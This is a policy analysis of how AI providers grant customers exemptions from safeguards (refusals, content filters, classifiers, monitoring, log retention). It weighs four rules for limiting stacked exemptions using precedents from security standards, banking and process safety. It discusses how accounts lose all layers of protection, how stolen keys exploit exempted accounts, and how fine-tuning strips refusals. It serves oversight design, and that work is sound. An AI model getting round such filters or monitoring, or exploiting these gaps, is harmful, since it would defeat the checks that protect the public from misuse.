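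This result favors the customer more than it supports the rule. The rule was satisfied, but the remaining refusals stopped almost nothing the testers wanted. But OpenAI's "reduced refusals" may loosen both the model and its filters, and the rule would then forbid them even for a customer whose every request is logged. That seems too strict, because loosening both in one field while keeping a full log is a reasonable offer to a penetration tester. The rule would be better if it allowed this and required customers to keep monitoring whenever they gave up either of the other layers.

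Confidentiality law can bar logging. For example, a hospital may not be allowed to let an AI company store its patients' notes, even if the company would prefer to.

Under the one-layer rule, the hospital could have zero data retention and keep its filters, so it wouldn't have to accept a log. Storage that the hospital controls may also satisfy many duties of confidentiality, since these concern who may see a record. The rule is harder to justify for the crisis service on Azure, which needs the self-harm filter off and its notes kept private. The service would have to choose between them, and its patients might be worse off either way.

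Limiting the rule to fields where a model could contribute to severe harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would solve most of this problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under that limit, the crisis service could turn off its self-harm filter and still have zero data retention, because its refusals and filters for weapons and hacking would stay in place.

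**Strict rules may push customers to rivals or to open-weight models.** Anyone can download and run open-weight models without a provider's filters or logs. The 2026 retention dispute, in which Anthropic made an exception to its new rule within three months, shows that this pressure is real.

If an honest bank moves to an open-weight model, attackers gain little, because they could already download the same model. The provider loses revenue, and the bank may get a weaker tool. If the bank instead moves to an equally capable hosted model with looser terms, a stolen key is as dangerous as before, and the rule has only moved the risk to another provider.

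The rule therefore works much better if the leading providers all adopt it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, could help. Under it, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if that protection is significantly better than its own and no more costly to implement. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime, and it might well argue that lost customers make the rule costly.

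### Precedents from other fields

#### Separation of duties

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency, includes separation of duties (AC-5). This measure requires an organisation to identify which duties different people must hold and to set access permissions to match. The purpose is to make it harder for someone to abuse their privileges without an accomplice, according to the explanation reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*.

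One of NIST's examples, that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, fits AI exemptions well. Loosening a customer's filters is an access decision and turning off its logs is an audit decision, so an account manager who could do both would hold the combination NIST warns about. NIST also notes that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider them together. A provider that handles cyber applications through a portal and zero data retention (ZDR) through its sales team has two such systems.

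The precedent supports separate decisions more than it supports a limit on exemptions. It is meant to stop staff from abusing their powers, but the staff who approved Calder's exemptions didn't abuse theirs. Two honest reviewers can each make a reasonable decision and still leave an account with no protection.

Separation of duties fits better inside the customer's own organisation. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) sends warnings to the customer, so the people who test networks with the model should not also review those warnings.

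#### Currency reports

US banks have to report large cash transactions to the Treasury. The threshold has long been $10,000. Section 1020.315 of the Treasury's anti-money-laundering regulations lets banks stop filing these reports for some customers, including government bodies, listed companies and certain established businesses that regularly handle a lot of cash. Otherwise, banks would file many useless reports on customers such as supermarkets that deposit their takings every day.

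The exemption removes only that control, and the regulation expressly preserves the bank's duty to report suspicious transactions by an exempt customer. For the ordinary businesses, the bank must also review eligibility every year and maintain a monitoring system that can detect such transactions. Of the three precedents, this is the closest to the one-layer rule.

Anthropic's ordinary ZDR terms resemble the bank exemption in that they still let Anthropic keep flagged sessions. But a bank keeps its own records of an exempt customer's account, so it can examine the transactions without having filed any currency reports. An AI provider that stores nothing has only its classifiers to detect suspicious use, and it may have lifted those for the customer too.

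The comparison has other limits. A currency report doesn't stop a transaction, so losing it is less serious than losing a filter. Banks also have a legal duty to keep the second control, while AI providers mostly write their own terms and can change them in a month.

#### Bypassing a safety system

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic systems that shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers sometimes have to bypass part of such a system to test or repair it while the plant keeps running. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, allows this only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The operators also need to know how long the bypass may last, and the plant keeps a log of bypasses.

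A typical compensating measure is an extra operator who watches a pressure gauge, ready to close a valve by hand. The standard thus supports the replacement rule and the scoping rule's time limit. It also provides for something AI providers lack, a single register of everything currently switched off. With such a register, whoever considered Calder's request for ZDR would have seen that Calder's cyber filter was already off.

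Three differences weaken the comparison:

- A bypass for a repair usually lasts hours or days, whereas an exemption may last as long as the contract.
- A pressure surge doesn't look for the valve that is out of service, but an attacker may seek out the exempted account.
- Engineers can estimate the remaining risk from years of equipment failures, and no AI provider has published comparable data.

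The second difference matters most. A plant can accept a short period of higher risk because an accident is unlikely to happen in that time. The same reasoning doesn't work for a provider, because thieves can choose to steal the keys that remove several safeguards.

### What developers' own frameworks require

#### Anthropic before and after 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic came close to adopting the replacement rule. It changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that systems open to everyone still had to pass intensive red-teaming, while sufficiently trusted users could get access under a combination of access controls and monitoring. A plan from the same month, still on Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates, described vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who needed adjusted safeguards.

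Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could share models that needed its third level of protection with reduced safeguards for trusted users. It first had to establish criteria for those users and show that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy listed vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response as controls that could be combined to meet this standard. Anthropic also had to document how models on other companies' platforms would meet its criteria, even if those platforms had different safeguards.

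That wording sets no limit on the number of layers a customer may lose, but each loss makes equivalence harder to demonstrate. Equivalence could mean that exempted accounts should produce no more successful attacks than ordinary ones. On the invented figures from earlier, Anthropic could then let about 4.8% of attackers reach accounts that lack only classifiers. The share falls to about 1.5% if the accounts also lack monitoring, and to 0.3% if they have no layers left. Vetting would therefore have to be about three times as selective to make up for the loss of monitoring.

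Anthropic never published a demonstration of this kind. In the table where the 2025 safeguards report matches each requirement to evidence, the entry for trusted users only refers to Anthropic's access controls. The public version is redacted, so a fuller argument may exist inside the company. Anthropic also didn't think anyone could yet put reliable numbers on the risk, so it interpreted the whole standard qualitatively, which made equivalence a judgement from the start.

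The 2026 policy no longer contains the test. Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its existing third-level protections, which include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". It says that specific lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid" and that it prefers to define what sort of argument a developer should make. It recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that their products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

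The new argument about all users has to cover exempted customers too, and could in principle be more demanding than the old comparison for one group. But nobody at Anthropic now has to answer a specific question when granting an exemption. Part of the old test may still apply in biology, because Anthropic promised to maintain its third-level protections, and the 2025 account of those protections included continued monitoring of exempted users. Removing both classifiers and monitoring would therefore arguably be a step down from what Anthropic promised.

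Neither version would clearly have governed the cyber programme. In 2025 the test applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber operations were only under investigation, although Anthropic was already considering tiered access for models with advanced cyber skills. The 2026 policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's main safety policy therefore provides the least coverage for the exemptions the company grants most openly.

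Anthropic's risk reports, published every three to six months, may reveal more, because the policy requires them to discuss noteworthy changes to the company's protections. The return of ZDR on its strongest models seems to qualify. The policy requires outside review of a report only in limited circumstances, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research.

#### OpenAI

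Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with High capability in a tracked field. The tracked fields include cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The framework's appendix of illustrative safeguards gives three grounds for concluding that malicious users won't cause severe harm. The model may resist attempts to misuse it, monitoring may catch misuse in time, or the people with access may be unlikely to cause harm. OpenAI calls the last one trust-based access. Trust counts as a safeguard here, so OpenAI could remove other protections for a customer it trusted enough and still satisfy the framework. The one-layer rule takes the opposite approach,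 on the assumption that any judgement of trust may be wrong.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, argues that the framework commits OpenAI to very little because it doesn't set a level of assurance. This criticism applies especially to exemptions. "Sufficiently" allows a strict policy or a lax one, while "equivalent" at least gives a point of comparison.

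OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no source shows that it has published the new version. It had just disclosed evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A mistaken exemption on such a model would do more harm than one on a 2025 model.

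OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes using several layers to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard" and evaluating at each stage of development and deployment whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The post does not describe applying this test to particular customers. If OpenAI applied it to each kind of customer account, it would have something close to the replacement rule.

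#### The EU code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and lists cyber offence among the risks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the chapter commit to safety measures that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit the way they release the model.

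The chapter's examples of such measures include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. It therefore treats vetted access as one more protection, as OpenAI does. The code has no specific test for cases where a provider then removes the other listed protections for a vetted user. A signatory still has to show that the model's overall risk is acceptable. A regulator could ask how exempted accounts figure in that assessment, but would have to think to raise the question.

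### The four rules applied to four customers

The table applies each rule to a combination that providers' published terms allow, or don't clearly forbid. It uses the one-layer rule without the amendment for customers who keep a full log.

| Customer | One layer at most | Every missing layer replaced | Separate decisions | Limited by field, workspace and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, guardrails off and modified monitoring | Forbidden | Forbidden; automated review has no proven equivalence | Unclear; separate forms, unknown reviewers | Forbidden; the storage exemption covers a whole subscription |
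| Bedrock, Anthropic's cyber programme with a retention exemption | Forbidden | Forbidden until the customer has a working substitute for logs | Probably permitted | Partly met; cyber filters only, and the interim exemption has an end date, but no logs in any field |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber in a ZDR project | Forbidden | Permitted only if Private Safety Processing works and vetting can stand in for refusals | Permitted on the published terms | Partly met; limited to a project, but no source shows a time limit |
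| Microsoft, fine-tuned model with filters off | Forbidden, unless tests show that refusals survived | Forbidden | Forbidden; nobody decides about the lost refusals | Forbidden; training can weaken refusals in any field |

Requiring separate decisions would be the most permissive rule. The Bedrock and OpenAI customers pass because they apply once for security work and once for confidentiality, which raise different questions and rely on different evidence. Yet neither account has an ordinary log. The rule governs how a provider reaches its decisions, so an account with hardly any protection can satisfy it.

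Scoping is better at keeping an exemption away from people who don't need it, and a provider could easily combine it with any of the other rules. It shouldn't be the only rule, because a red team's workspace is the one a thief would most want to access.

The choice is therefore mainly between the one-layer rule and the replacement rule. The replacement rule is better in principle because it depends on how much protection remains. But a provider that can't show its substitute works is only asserting that it meets the rule. For the most dangerous fields, a sensible policy would start from the one-layer rule but let a customer whose activity is fully logged have looser refusals and filters in one field. A provider could go further once it had run test attacks on an account with the customer's exact settings and published the results.

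OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber customer comes closest to qualifying under the replacement rule. Private Safety Processing lets OpenAI act on a warning without the customer's agreement, whereas EFS may not let Anthropic do so. However, no test of OpenAI's system has been published. If one showed that the system performed well, the customer could keep its present terms.

The others would have to change their arrangements slightly. Microsoft could require its customer to use a separate subscription with ordinary monitoring for deployments whose guardrails are off. The bank on Bedrock could move its red team to Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic can store and review the traffic. Both customers could keep confidential work elsewhere without logs, giving up confidentiality only for the requests that need looser filters.

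A provider can handle the fine-tuning customer more simply, by leaving the filters on. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards, and that a model might fail red-teaming if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. Until tests covering every dangerous field show otherwise, a provider applying any of these rules should treat a fine-tuned model as having lost its refusals.
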